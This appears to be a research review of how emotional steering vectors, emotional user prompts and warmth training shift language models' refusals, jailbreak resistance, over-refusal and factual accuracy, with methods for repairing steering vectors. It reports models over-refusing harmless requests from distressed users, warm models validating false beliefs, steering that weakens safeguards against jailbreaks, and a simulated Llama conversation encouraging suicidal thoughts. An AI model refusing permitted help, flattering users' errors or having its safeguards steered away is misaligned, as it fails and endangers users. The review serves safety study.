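Sun and colleagues propose that axes fitted to emotion words affect refusal through lexical mediation, meaning that steering works through the emotional associations of particular words. Refusals and helpful replies tend to open with different words. Llama began 83% of its refusals with "I", usually in "I can't", compared with 5% of its compliant replies, which often began with "Here" or "Yes". If steering makes one group of openings more likely, the rest of the reply tends to match that opening.

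The last stage of the model shows how this could happen. It gives each word a score h · u, where h is the final activation and u is a vector belonging to that word. Adding αa to the activation, where a is an emotion axis, changes the gap between a compliant word and a refusing word by

α a · (u_comply − u_refuse)

A positive α favours compliance if compliant words lie further along the axis than refusal words. Sun and colleagues found typical compliant words on the pleasant side of the emotional map, opposite the refusal words.

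#### How strong is the evidence?

The positions of refusal and compliant words support the general idea but not the special role of arousal. Refusal words average −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while compliant words average 0.012 and about zero. The gap is about three times as wide along valence, which suggests that valence should affect refusal more strongly and consistently than arousal, but the experiments found the opposite. Sun and colleagues also report an angle that would put the gap mostly along arousal, but it does not match their averages.

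When they stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 of these words while it wrote, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Doing the same with 21 random words did not change the rate. Whether the model keeps refusing therefore depends heavily on a small set of words.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect of steering also collapses when these scores are frozen, but their numbers don't clearly show this. Slightly lower arousal raised refusal from 86.5% to 90.0% under normal conditions, and from 26.0% to 44.0% with the scores frozen. Freezing the scores lowered refusal overall but increased the effect of steering from 3.5 to 18 percentage points. The frozen scores came from the start of the reply, where steering may already have changed them, so this result is compatible with lexical mediation but doesn't rule out another mechanism.

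Individual neurons appear to contribute little to refusal. Switching off the 50 neurons most closely aligned with refusal words lowered refusal by about 2%, and switching off 500 lowered it by about 5%.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that lexical mediation may not be the only mechanism. Steering could also affect how the model plans a reply or which earlier words it attends to, but they measured neither. They have not traced the full path from the emotion axes to the choice of words, and they relied on automatic tools to judge the emotion in the text.

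Their comparison with the refusal direction weakens the simpler explanation that an emotion vector reduces refusal by pointing partly away from that direction, as in the two-number example with the warmth vector. In Llama, the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the valence–arousal plane, at an angle of 86.5°. Moving one unit in the plane therefore changes the position along the refusal direction by at most about 0.06 units, the cosine of that angle. The small overlap does have the expected sign, with refusal on the unpleasant, low-arousal side.

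### E-STEER and the sense of control

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that some emotional settings make a model safer. Their method, E-STEER, adds a third scale, dominance, which is how much in control a person feels. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, but anger usually involves more dominance.

The researchers gave Qwen3 8B pairs of prompts with the same task and different emotional labels. A sparse autoencoder then split the activations into features, and the researchers kept those that changed most consistently between the labels. These features provided a steering direction for each scale, with settings from −10 to 10. On HarmBench, they measured the probability of a safety risk, which included harmful, biased and false output. The largest reported improvements over the neutral setting were:

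| Setting | Reduction in safety risk |
|---|---|
| Valence at −3 | 52.7% |
| Arousal at −3 | 21.7% |
| Dominance at +6 | 68.3% |

These are relative reductions. A fall of 52.7% would take a risk of 20% to about 9.5%, not to below zero.

The best results for valence and arousal came at moderate settings, so stronger steering did not keep making the model safer. Sun, Li and colleagues found similar patterns with JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, and with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They warn that steering gpt-oss-20b to be highly excited or confident could still bypass its safeguards. High dominance therefore does not guarantee safety, although it gave the best score in Qwen.

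A more basic problem with the dominance result is that the 68.3% may mostly reflect indiscriminate refusal. At high settings, the model often gave a generic reply that it could not answer, and the share of valid answers fell sharply. The researchers report no test on harmless requests, the test that revealed the drawback of low arousal in Llama.

In both studies, low arousal reduced harmful compliance. Both also showed that an unpleasant tone can make a model more cautious, although in Llama the clearest evidence was over-refusal. However, in the first study refusal fell steadily as arousal rose, while in E-STEER the safest arousal setting was only slightly below neutral.

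This difference may come from the measurements. A refusal rate keeps rising as a model declines more requests, but a risk score can get worse again if strong steering produces false or biased text. The steering directions also come from different material, emotional Reddit comments in one case and labelled tasks in the other. The E-STEER researchers report that randomly chosen features had much weaker effects than theirs on logic problems, but they report no such comparison for safety. Their results are therefore a good reason to test several steering strengths, but only weak evidence that any particular emotion makes a model safer.

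### When the user's message is emotional

Emotional wording in a prompt can also affect refusal, and using it requires no access to the model's internals. Sun and colleagues placed short pieces of bad news, such as "Your life is in a mess", before the requests in their refusal tests. All 15 moved Llama's activations toward unpleasant, low-arousal emotions, and the one that moved them most increased refusal by 30%. That figure does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so some of the increase could be over-refusal.

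Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, tested harmless and harmful requests separately, using 256 of each. They placed either a calm or a distressed sentence before each request. In one example, the user asked for help constructing a fictional story that may resemble a deception. After a calm opening, Llama gave a list of steps. When the user said their thoughts were racing and they felt deeply distressed, the model declined and suggested a mental health professional.

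On held-out requests, scored automatically, distress raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama and from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3 8B. The share of harmful requests answered stayed at zero in Llama and rose to only 0.5% in Qwen. In this test, distress mostly led the models to refuse users help they should have received.

Distress combines negative valence with high arousal. If arousal in a prompt worked like arousal steering, the models should have refused less. The negative valence may have outweighed the arousal, or the comparison may be wrong because a user's distress is not the same as a distressed tone in the reply. Claude represents the emotions of the current speaker and the listener largely separately, so the two could easily affect refusal differently.

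The same experiment suggests that the first word of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse. In Llama, typical refusal words were more probable than compliant ones at the start of the reply for 108 of 128 harmless requests from distressed users, yet the model left only 30 unanswered. In Qwen, this happened for only 17 requests, and most of the requests that the automatic count marked as refused were not among them. If word choice mediates the effect on refusals, later words must also be involved, at least in Qwen.

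The emotion in a speaker's voice can also affect whether a model refuses. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested models that accept speech, using spoken harmful instructions that varied in emotion but kept the same words and speaker characteristics. Some emotions led to far more unsafe replies than others, and moderate intensity was often riskier than strong intensity. A safety test that uses only neutral and strongly emotional speech could therefore miss the worst cases.

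### Can tone change without changing the decision?

A refusal rate measures how often the model declines, so it can miss a caring reply that never says "I can't" but still doesn't answer the request. Miao and colleagues measured both the decision and the tone by sorting replies into four groups. A direct answer handles the request without mentioning the user's feelings, while an empathetic answer handles the request and acknowledges the feelings. An empathetic deflection acknowledges the feelings but ignores the request, and an explicit refusal declines it.

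They applied this to harmless requests that followed a distressed sentence. They then had a model rewrite the requests so that the distress was part of the question itself, and sorted the new replies in the same way:

| Reply | Llama, distress stated first | Llama, distress woven in | Qwen, distress stated first | Qwen, distress woven in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68 | 56 | 49 | 8 |
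| Empathetic answer | 30 | 27 | 61 | 78 |
| Empathetic deflection | 5 | 34 | 10 | 36 |
| Explicit refusal | 25 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 128 | 124 | 128 | 124 |

Weaving in the distress reduced explicit refusals but greatly increased deflections. In Llama, unanswered requests rose from 30 (23%) to 41 (33%). The automatic refusal rate, based on phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", fell from 21% to 7%, wrongly suggesting that the model had become much more helpful.

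The phrase count can also overstate refusals, because a reply that starts with "I'm sorry" and then answers the question still counts as one. This may explain why Qwen's refusal rate by this count was 23% when the distress came first, although only 14% of its replies left the request unanswered. The reported jump from 5.7% may so partly reflect a more sympathetic tone. Miao and colleagues sorted only the replies to distressed users into the four groups, so the size of the real increase is uncertain.

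More capable judges can make related errors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe a joyful reply that tried to correct a stereotype about crime in Berlin but focused mostly on the celebrations after the fall of the Wall. The automatic judge missed the correction and marked the reply as a failure. Measuring a steered model's decisions therefore requires a judge that can identify them despite the emotional language.

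The 78 empathetic answers from Qwen show that a model can be warm and helpful in the same answer. The decision to answer or refuse and the tone still influenced each other, however. When Miao and colleagues steered the models to refuse fewer harmless requests, the models answered more of the requests that began with a statement of distress, but empathetic answers to those requests fell from 30 to 24 in Llama and from 61 to 49 in Qwen.

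#### The same refusal in a different style

Research on refusal directions gives more direct evidence that the style of a refusal can vary while the decision stays the same. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions all make a model decline, but on two test prompts they produced different styles of refusal. Across a larger set of prompts, the most common kind of refusal also depended on the direction. Some replies gave a reason, some claimed not to understand, and others simply declined.

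*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated two of these styles in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Strengthening one group of features made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions using safety language. For example, it called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Strengthening another group produced 7 refusals in which the model said that, as a language model, it could not personally learn or experience things. Strengthening random features produced no refusals in 150 attempts. The choice of features therefore affected the stated reason as well as the refusal rate. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar split between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety.

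These styles differ mainly in the reasons they give, so the experiments don't show that a vector could make a refusal kinder without weakening it. Comparisons between existing models are more encouraging. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and recorded each decision to answer or refuse separately from its wording. All the models refused most of the requests, but their manner varied widely. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. Training changed many other things about the models over those two years, but the results show that models can refuse without apologising.

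Sympathetic wording does not always make a refusal kind. Li and colleagues found the most empathy in replies about suicide and self-harm, yet around 40% of the refusals in that category also presented the user's request as wrong. In other categories, some replies that counted as empathetic suggested that the user might be mentally ill. A person in distress could feel judged by such a reply, even though it contains the caring phrases that raise an empathy score.

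## Can the harm to refusal be removed from a steering vector?

Researchers have removed most of the harm to refusal from steering vectors for a few traits, such as power-seeking, but have not yet tested such repairs on vectors for empathy or warmth. The simplest repair subtracts the part of the vector that points away from refusal, but this leaves most of the harm in place. A learned correction works much better. Some other methods keep the vector unchanged and adjust the steering strength according to the model's activations.

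### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They chose nine traits with no explicit link to refusal, including sycophancy, openness and a survival instinct, and made a vector for each using contrastive activation addition. They steered each model at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The requests were plain or in one of two jailbreak forms.

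Steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests. On jailbreaks, the change was often above 30 points and ranged from a fall of 50 to a rise of 57. The sycophancy and openness vectors generally raised harmful compliance, as their names might suggest. A vector for cooperating with other AI systems lowered it, which is harder to explain from the vector's meaning.

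The angle between a vector and the refusal direction was a better guide. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a line through the results for its nine vectors:

change in harmful compliance per unit of strength ≈ γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

Here cos(v, r) is the cosine similarity between the trait vector v and the refusal direction r. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, this similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variance between vectors. The slope γ₁ was negative, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made the models less safe. In Qwen2.5 14B, the slope was about −181, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 should raise harmful compliance by about 18 points more per unit of strength than one at right angles to the refusal direction.

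In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, the overlap explained only 2% of the variance. But all these figures come from one of the two jailbreak forms. In the same model, the overlap explained 66% of the variance on plain requests and 88% on the other jailbreak form. The larger models ranged from 61% to 98% on those two prompt types, so the smallest model is less of an exception than the 2% suggests.

The same overlap affects how often models refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed away from refusal reduced this over-refusal, and one that pointed toward refusal increased it sharply. Vectors with purely practical aims can make jailbreaks more successful. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect when steering toward compliance or a particular data format.

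### Subtracting the overlap

If overlap causes the harm, the obvious repair is to remove it from the vector before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Suppose a model represents each token with two numbers, the first for tone and the second for refusal. The refusal direction r is (0, 1) and the tone vector v is (0.8, −0.6). A harmful request produces the activations (0.2, 1.0). Steering at strength 1 adds v to them, giving (1.0, 0.4), so the tone is warmer but the refusal component drops from 1.0 to 0.4.

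The overlap v · r is −0.6. Removing it gives (0.8, −0.6) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). Steering with this repaired vector changes the activations to (1.0, 1.0). The tone is the same as with the original vector, and the refusal component stays at 1.0.

The repair changes only the steering vector the developer adds. Deleting the refusal direction from the activations would instead set the second number to 0 and make the model refuse less.

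The repair helped much less in real models than in the example. Li and colleagues averaged the size of the change in harmful compliance, whether up or down, over all traits and steering strengths. The repair reduced this average by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. In Qwen2.5 14B, for instance, the average change on one jailbreak form fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

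Overlap can explain over 85% of the variance, yet removing it undoes only about a fifth of the effect. This may be because vectors that point away from r also tend to point away from other directions involved in refusal. The overlap would then predict the harm well but cause only part of it.

### Why most of the harm remains

Li and colleagues give two likely reasons. The first is that refusal involves more than one direction. Suppose the vectors in the example have a third number, a second refusal direction is (0, 0, 1), and the tone vector is (0.8, −0.6, −0.8). Subtracting the overlap with the first refusal direction leaves (0.8, 0, −0.8), which still lowers the second refusal component by 0.8.

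Even several directions may not be enough to capture refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tested groups of up to five directions in small Llama and Qwen models and found that they failed to do so in general contexts.

The second reason is that later layers can turn a change in tone into a change in refusal, even if the vector is at right angles to the refusal direction at the layer where the developer adds it.

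Subtracting a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction may work especially poorly for emotional steering. Raising arousal made Llama 3.1 8B refuse less, perhaps through its effect on word choice, even though the arousal axis barely overlaps with the refusal direction. Removing that overlap would therefore leave the vector almost unchanged.

### Learning which component to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, kept the subtraction but stopped assuming that the standard refusal direction is the right thing to subtract. Their method starts with a random direction r̂ and adjusts it by trial, measuring how the model behaves when they steer with the repaired vector. It has three objectives:

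1. **Safety:** on harmful requests, the repaired vector should not make refusal less likely than it is without steering.
2. **Intended effect:** on prompts that bring out the trait, the model should write much as it does with the original vector.
3. **Over-refusal:** on harmless requests, the repaired vector should not make refusal more likely than it is without steering.

To put these into symbols, let P₀ be the unsteered model's probabilities for the next token, P_v those with the original vector, and P* those with the repaired one. Counting actual refusals would not give the smooth measure that training needs, so Li and Kasneci used the probabilities of a short list R of tokens common in refusals, such as "cannot":

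D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) log[P(s) / Q(s)], summed over the tokens s in R

The method then looks for the direction r̂ that minimises L_safety while keeping the other two quantities within limits:

L_safety = average of D(P₀ ‖ P*) on harmful requests

L_effect = average of KL(P* ‖ P_v) on trait prompts, at most ε_e

L_over = average of D(P* ‖ P₀) on harmless requests, at most ε_f

KL is the same sum over the whole vocabulary instead of just R, so the second objective protects the full wording of the reply. The limit ε_e was 0.003 or 0.005, depending on the model, and ε_f was 0.

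Suppose R contains a single token, and the unsteered model gives it a probability of 0.8 on a harmful request. If steering halves this to 0.4, D is 0.8 × log 2, or about 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, D is about −0.09. Because the safety term can go below zero, the method keeps increasing refusal even after it has removed the harm, until it reaches one of the limits.

The limits work through two weights that change during training:

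L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_over − ε_f)

Each weight rises while its limit is exceeded and falls while the value is below the limit, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. Finally, the method stretches the repaired vector to the original's length. Li and Kasneci used 1,844 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models often wrongly refuse, and 800 or 900 prompts for each trait. Repairing one vector took about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor for the smaller models and two hours for the largest. This is much longer than making a vector takes, but the repaired vector is no slower to use.

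### How well the learned removal worked

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, which here means describing itself as a language model. The table gives the average harmful compliance over these three traits, on plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, at strength 1:

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Simple removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
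| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

In Qwen2.5 14B, steering nearly tripled the rate of compliance with harmful requests. Simple removal undid less than half of the increase, while learned removal brought the rate slightly below its level without steering. The results also held for three kinds of jailbreak not used in training, so the method had learned to do more than block familiar wording.

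The repair did not remove all of the harm. Li and Kasneci found that harmful compliance with the repaired vectors, averaged over the three traits, was at most 4.6 points above the unsteered rate for every model, jailbreak and strength. The repair worked less well for corrigibility in Llama. At strength 1.5, the repaired vector still raised harmful compliance by 12.5 points on one kind of jailbreak, compared with 47.2 points for the original.

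When GPT-4o scored the traits on a 0-to-10 scale, the repaired vectors had on average 88% of their original effect in Qwen2.5 14B, 105% in Qwen2.5 7B and 113% in Llama. Over-refusal on XSTest was at most 3.2 points higher than without steering.

#### Why the repaired vector can be stronger

Li and Kasneci suggest that the vector has a larger effect after losing the harmful component because that component was partly competing with the intended effect. A simpler explanation is that stretching the vector back to its old length enlarges the remaining components, as the two-number example can show.

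Suppose the method learns to remove the direction (0.28, −0.96) from the tone vector (0.8, −0.6). This leaves (0.576, 0.168), which becomes (0.96, 0.28) when stretched to the original length of 1. The repaired vector changes the tone by 0.96 instead of 0.8 and raises the refusal component by 0.28 instead of lowering it. The learned removal can therefore add a little refusal as well as remove the harm. In both Qwen models, however, the repaired vectors usually lowered harmful compliance at negative strengths too, where this toy vector would raise it.

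#### Why one direction is enough

Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight learned directions, but none of these gave a better balance than removing one. Refusal could still involve several directions, because for any single vector, removing a group of directions is the same as removing one well-chosen combination of them. In the three-number example, removing the single direction (0, −0.6, −0.8) from (0.8, −0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.8, 0, 0), which affects neither refusal direction.

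That combination differs for each vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, the increase in harmful compliance fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned specifically for that vector brought harmful compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. A developer would therefore probably have to train a new correction to repair a warmth vector.

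#### What happens without the limits

The results for the corrigibility vector in Llama show why the method needs all three objectives. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model at strength 1:

| Vector | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Corrigibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | −1.8 | +1.68 |
| Learned removal, both limits | +1.6 | −1.8 | +1.75 |
| Without the over-refusal limit | +0.2 | +13.2 | +1.50 |
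| Without the effect limit | −0.7 | +9.8 | −1.34 |
| Without either limit | −0.7 | +50.4 | −4.15 |

With neither limit, the model refused about half of the harmless requests.

Even with the limits in place, there is still a trade-off between safety and the vector's effect on the trait. In Qwen2.5 14B, the original power-seeking vector raised the trait score by 1.64. With a strict effect limit of 0.001, the repaired vector raised it by 1.52 and lowered harmful compliance to 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. Relaxing the limit to 0.01 lowered harmful compliance by only another 1.3 points and cut the increase in the trait score to 0.65.

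### Would it work on an empathy vector?

The main gap in this evidence is that Li and Kasneci did not repair a vector for empathy, warmth or any emotion. They tested three further vectors in Qwen2.5 7B, of which conciseness is the closest to tone because it affects the model's writing style more than its goals. The original conciseness vector raised average harmful compliance from 24.5% to 32.5%. The repaired vector lowered it to 12.2% and shortened replies about as much as the original did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for sympathetic replies, which are very different from short ones.

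The list of refusal tokens creates a practical problem. For the Qwen models, it includes "sorry" and the two halves of "understand", "under" and "stand". These words are as common in comforting replies, such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this", as they are in refusals. On harmless messages, the over-refusal limit would count that sentence as a step toward refusal, so the repair might remove some of the empathy it was meant to keep. On harmful requests, a sympathetic opening could satisfy the safety objective even if the model went on to help. Repairing an empathy vector would require a different list, or a judge that evaluates the whole reply.

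The effect objective could also miss changes within empathy. Ha and colleagues found that steering toward one part of empathy can reduce another, so a model steered with a repaired vector might still sound supportive on average while asking more questions and offering less comfort. Detecting this would require a separate score for each part.

Two other studies come close to the missing test. Ogasawara and colleagues partly separated a warmth vector from a sycophancy vector, but they did not measure refusal. Miao and colleagues measured refusal, but the emotion was in the user's message instead of the steering vector. They recorded how a statement of distress shifted 32 sparse autoencoder features linked to refusal, then subtracted a multiple of the average shift whenever the user was distressed.

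This reduced the share of harmless requests left unanswered from 21.4% to 7.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 22.9% to 7.3% in Qwen3 8B. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero in Llama and reached 2.1% in Qwen. A single refusal direction at the same strength lowered Llama's share of unanswered harmless requests only to 17.2%, which is further evidence that one standard direction is too crude.

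However, Miao and colleagues had to subtract 20 times the measured shift in Llama and 10 times in Qwen. Subtracting the shift at its actual size lowered refusal rates by only 0.5 points in Llama and 4.2 in Qwen. The larger subtraction therefore seems to push the models away from refusal in general more than it reverses the effect of the distress. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 65.0% to 61.5%.

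Building the vector from better examples might prevent some of the harm to refusal before any repair. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a vector for constructive refusals that contrasts refusals that give an explanation with bare refusals of the same harmful requests. Because the model refuses in both sets, subtracting one from the other should cancel much of the refusal component, and the researchers then remove the remaining overlap with the refusal direction. A developer could build a vector for kinder refusals the same way, from gentle and curt refusals of identical requests.

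### Steering only when the situation calls for it

A repaired vector still adds the same amount to every reply. Conditional steering makes the addition depend on the model's current activations.

A mild version sets a trait to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. If u is the trait direction, scaled to length 1, and t is the target, Ogasawara and colleagues use

h′ = h + (t − h · u)u

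With a target of 1.0, steering moves a reply at 0.9 on the warmth direction by 0.1 and a reply at 0.2 by 0.8. This adds little warmth to a reply that is already warm, but it applies the same rule whether or not the request is harmful.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, made that distinction for the refusal direction. They replaced the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, a grid of learned numbers that turns the current activations into a steering vector:

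h′ = h + λΔh

To learn Δ, they first recorded activations on harmless prompts and found the directions in which these activations have almost no component. They allowed Δ to respond only to those directions, so Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts. Then they fitted Δ so that Δh is close to the refusal direction for harmful prompts. For example, if harmless activations look like (a, 0) and harmful ones like (a, 1), Δh can be the second number times the refusal direction.

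In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of jailbreaks that the model resisted from 48% to 92%, while the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 91.2%. Adding the refusal direction to every prompt stopped all the jailbreaks, but the model then answered only 4% of the safe prompts. The results were similar in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

A badly chosen condition can do its own damage. An earlier method switched refusal steering on whenever the activations looked similar enough to those for harmful prompts. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, all three models then scored zero on two sets of maths problems, apparently because the method mistook the problems for harmful requests. (Confusingly, this method and the learned removal of Li and Kasneci are both called CAST.)

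A developer could combine AlphaSteer with a warmth vector, or train a similar matrix to add warmth to ordinary messages and nothing to harmful requests. Sheng and colleagues tested neither. The first option is risky because Δ learns to recognize harmless activations from unsteered examples. A warmth vector could shift harmless activations in directions that Δ treats as harmful, and the model might then refuse people who need support.

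#### Limiting drift in emotional conversations

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition that does not require sorting requests into harmful and harmless. The researchers took a model's average activations when it behaves as its usual helpful self and subtracted its average activations when it plays other characters. The resulting direction measures how close the model is to its default character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users tended to move models away from that character. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

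Their safeguard, activation capping, acts only when the activations leave their normal range. With a as the direction, scaled to length 1, and τ as the lowest normal value, the rule amounts to

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · a)a

If τ is 0.8, activations at 1.0 stay unchanged, and activations at 0.4 move back up to 0.8. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable, and that it lessened the harm in the conversation with the distressed user.

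Capping could suit a warm model, since it leaves most replies unchanged and takes effect in conversations where drift is most dangerous. It could also cancel some of the warmth, though that probably depends on the model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to the default character include "supportive" and "patient", so a warmth vector might rarely trigger the cap. In Gemma 2 27B, the closest traits include "calm" and "methodical", so a more effusive tone could move the model further from its default.

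## Does training a model to be warm make it less reliable?

Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more likely to accept a user's mistake, but warmth is probably not the only cause. Ibrahim and colleagues found more errors in all five models they trained for warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, replied that training on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone does similar damage. Their controls show that the training data can cause much of the harm, at least in small models. But the controls do not rule out warmth as a cause, and their own tests provide some of the best evidence against using a warm tone everywhere.

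### Making a warm model

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and balanced them across factual, creative, technical and other kinds of request. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", keeping every fact and adding little length. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies by hand.

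They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on this material. They tracked warmth with a score that compares the probability GPT-2, an older model, assigns to a text after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". The score rose most during the first two passes through the data, so they tested the models as they were after the second pass.

This score is a poor measure of empathy. When Shi and colleagues tried it on short replies, "Just OK." scored 0.187 and a longer, sympathetic reply scored 0.091. But the published examples leave little doubt that the models became warmer. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral model began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and then presented the escape as a serious possibility.

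### Errors, sad users and false beliefs

The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. The researchers rephrased the medical exam questions as questions about a relative. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers also marked 235 of them. One agreed with GPT-4o on 90% and the other on 86%.

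Training models to be warm raised their error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for the mix of models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points. The warm replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length as well reduced the average rise only slightly, to 7.0 points.

The researchers also added sentences about the user's feelings, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how warm training changed each model's accuracy, in percentage points:

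| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Small | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

When users expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points on average, while happiness and anger made no clear difference. Sadness made the gap much wider in both Llama models and Qwen, but narrowed it in Mistral and GPT-4o.

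When users stated a false belief, the gap widened from 7.6 to 11.0 points across all versions of the questions. About two-thirds of the larger gap was present even when users didn't suggest a wrong answer, so the remaining 3.4 points are the better estimate of how much warmth added to sycophancy rather than to ordinary error.

The headline figures sound worse than these averages. The 2025 preprint's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, which fits the hardest conditions better than the plain questions. When the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) summarised it as showing that training for warmth makes chatbots up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The preprint's title said that such training makes models less reliable, but the published title says more cautiously that it "can reduce accuracy".

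### Refusals and general ability

Ibrahim and colleagues ran two standard ability tests, because a model damaged by careless training would probably do worse at everything. On school mathematics (GSM8K), no model lost more than 3 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, four of the five stayed within about 2 points of their original scores. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, fell from 63.8% to 55.2%, a sign that training had done it some general damage.

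Warm training changed every model's refusal rate on harmful requests by less than 2 percentage points. GPT-4o refused 98.7% before and 98.5% after. The requests came from AdvBench, which words them bluntly. Steering vectors that barely affect refusal of such requests can have large effects on jailbreaks, so this test could have missed a similar weakness in warm models.

The two Llama models did become less likely to decline medical questions. The original Llama 3.1 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version declined 50. For the 8B model, the number fell from 708 to 56. The researchers excluded refusals from the error rates and identified them by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they would have missed any that a warm model worded more gently. Still, a model that declines less often has more chances to give bad medical advice.

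### The models trained to be cold

To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any facts lost or distorted in the warm rewriting would probably be lost or distorted in the cold replies too.

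Training the models to be cold did little or no harm. On plain questions, Qwen's accuracy went from 82.6% to 81.4% and Llama's rose from 78.3% to 85.4%. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that the loss of reliability came from warmth rather than from fine-tuning itself.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a cold model is not a neutral comparison. Llama's improvement suggests that a cold style can itself raise accuracy, which could hide damage caused by training on the conversations.

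### Training with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues added the missing neutral model. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset with more conversations (15,870) and made three versions of it: one with the original replies, one with every reply rewritten to be warm, and one with each reply's tone suited to the request. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model on each version.

The table compares the original replies ("no tone") with the warm ones. Each figure is the change from the untrained model on a scale from 0 to 1:

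| Test | Llama: no tone | Llama: warm | Qwen3: no tone | Qwen3: warm | DeepSeek: no tone | DeepSeek: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
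| Honesty (MASK) | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.11 |

If warmth had caused the losses, the warm models should have done clearly worse than the ones trained with no change of tone. On these five tests, the warm model trailed by more than 0.01 in only three cases: general knowledge in Llama and Qwen3, and mathematics in Qwen3. The gap was 0.04 in each. In DeepSeek, the warm model did better on all five tests. Llama's entire 0.09 loss on misconceptions also appeared when it was trained with no change of tone.

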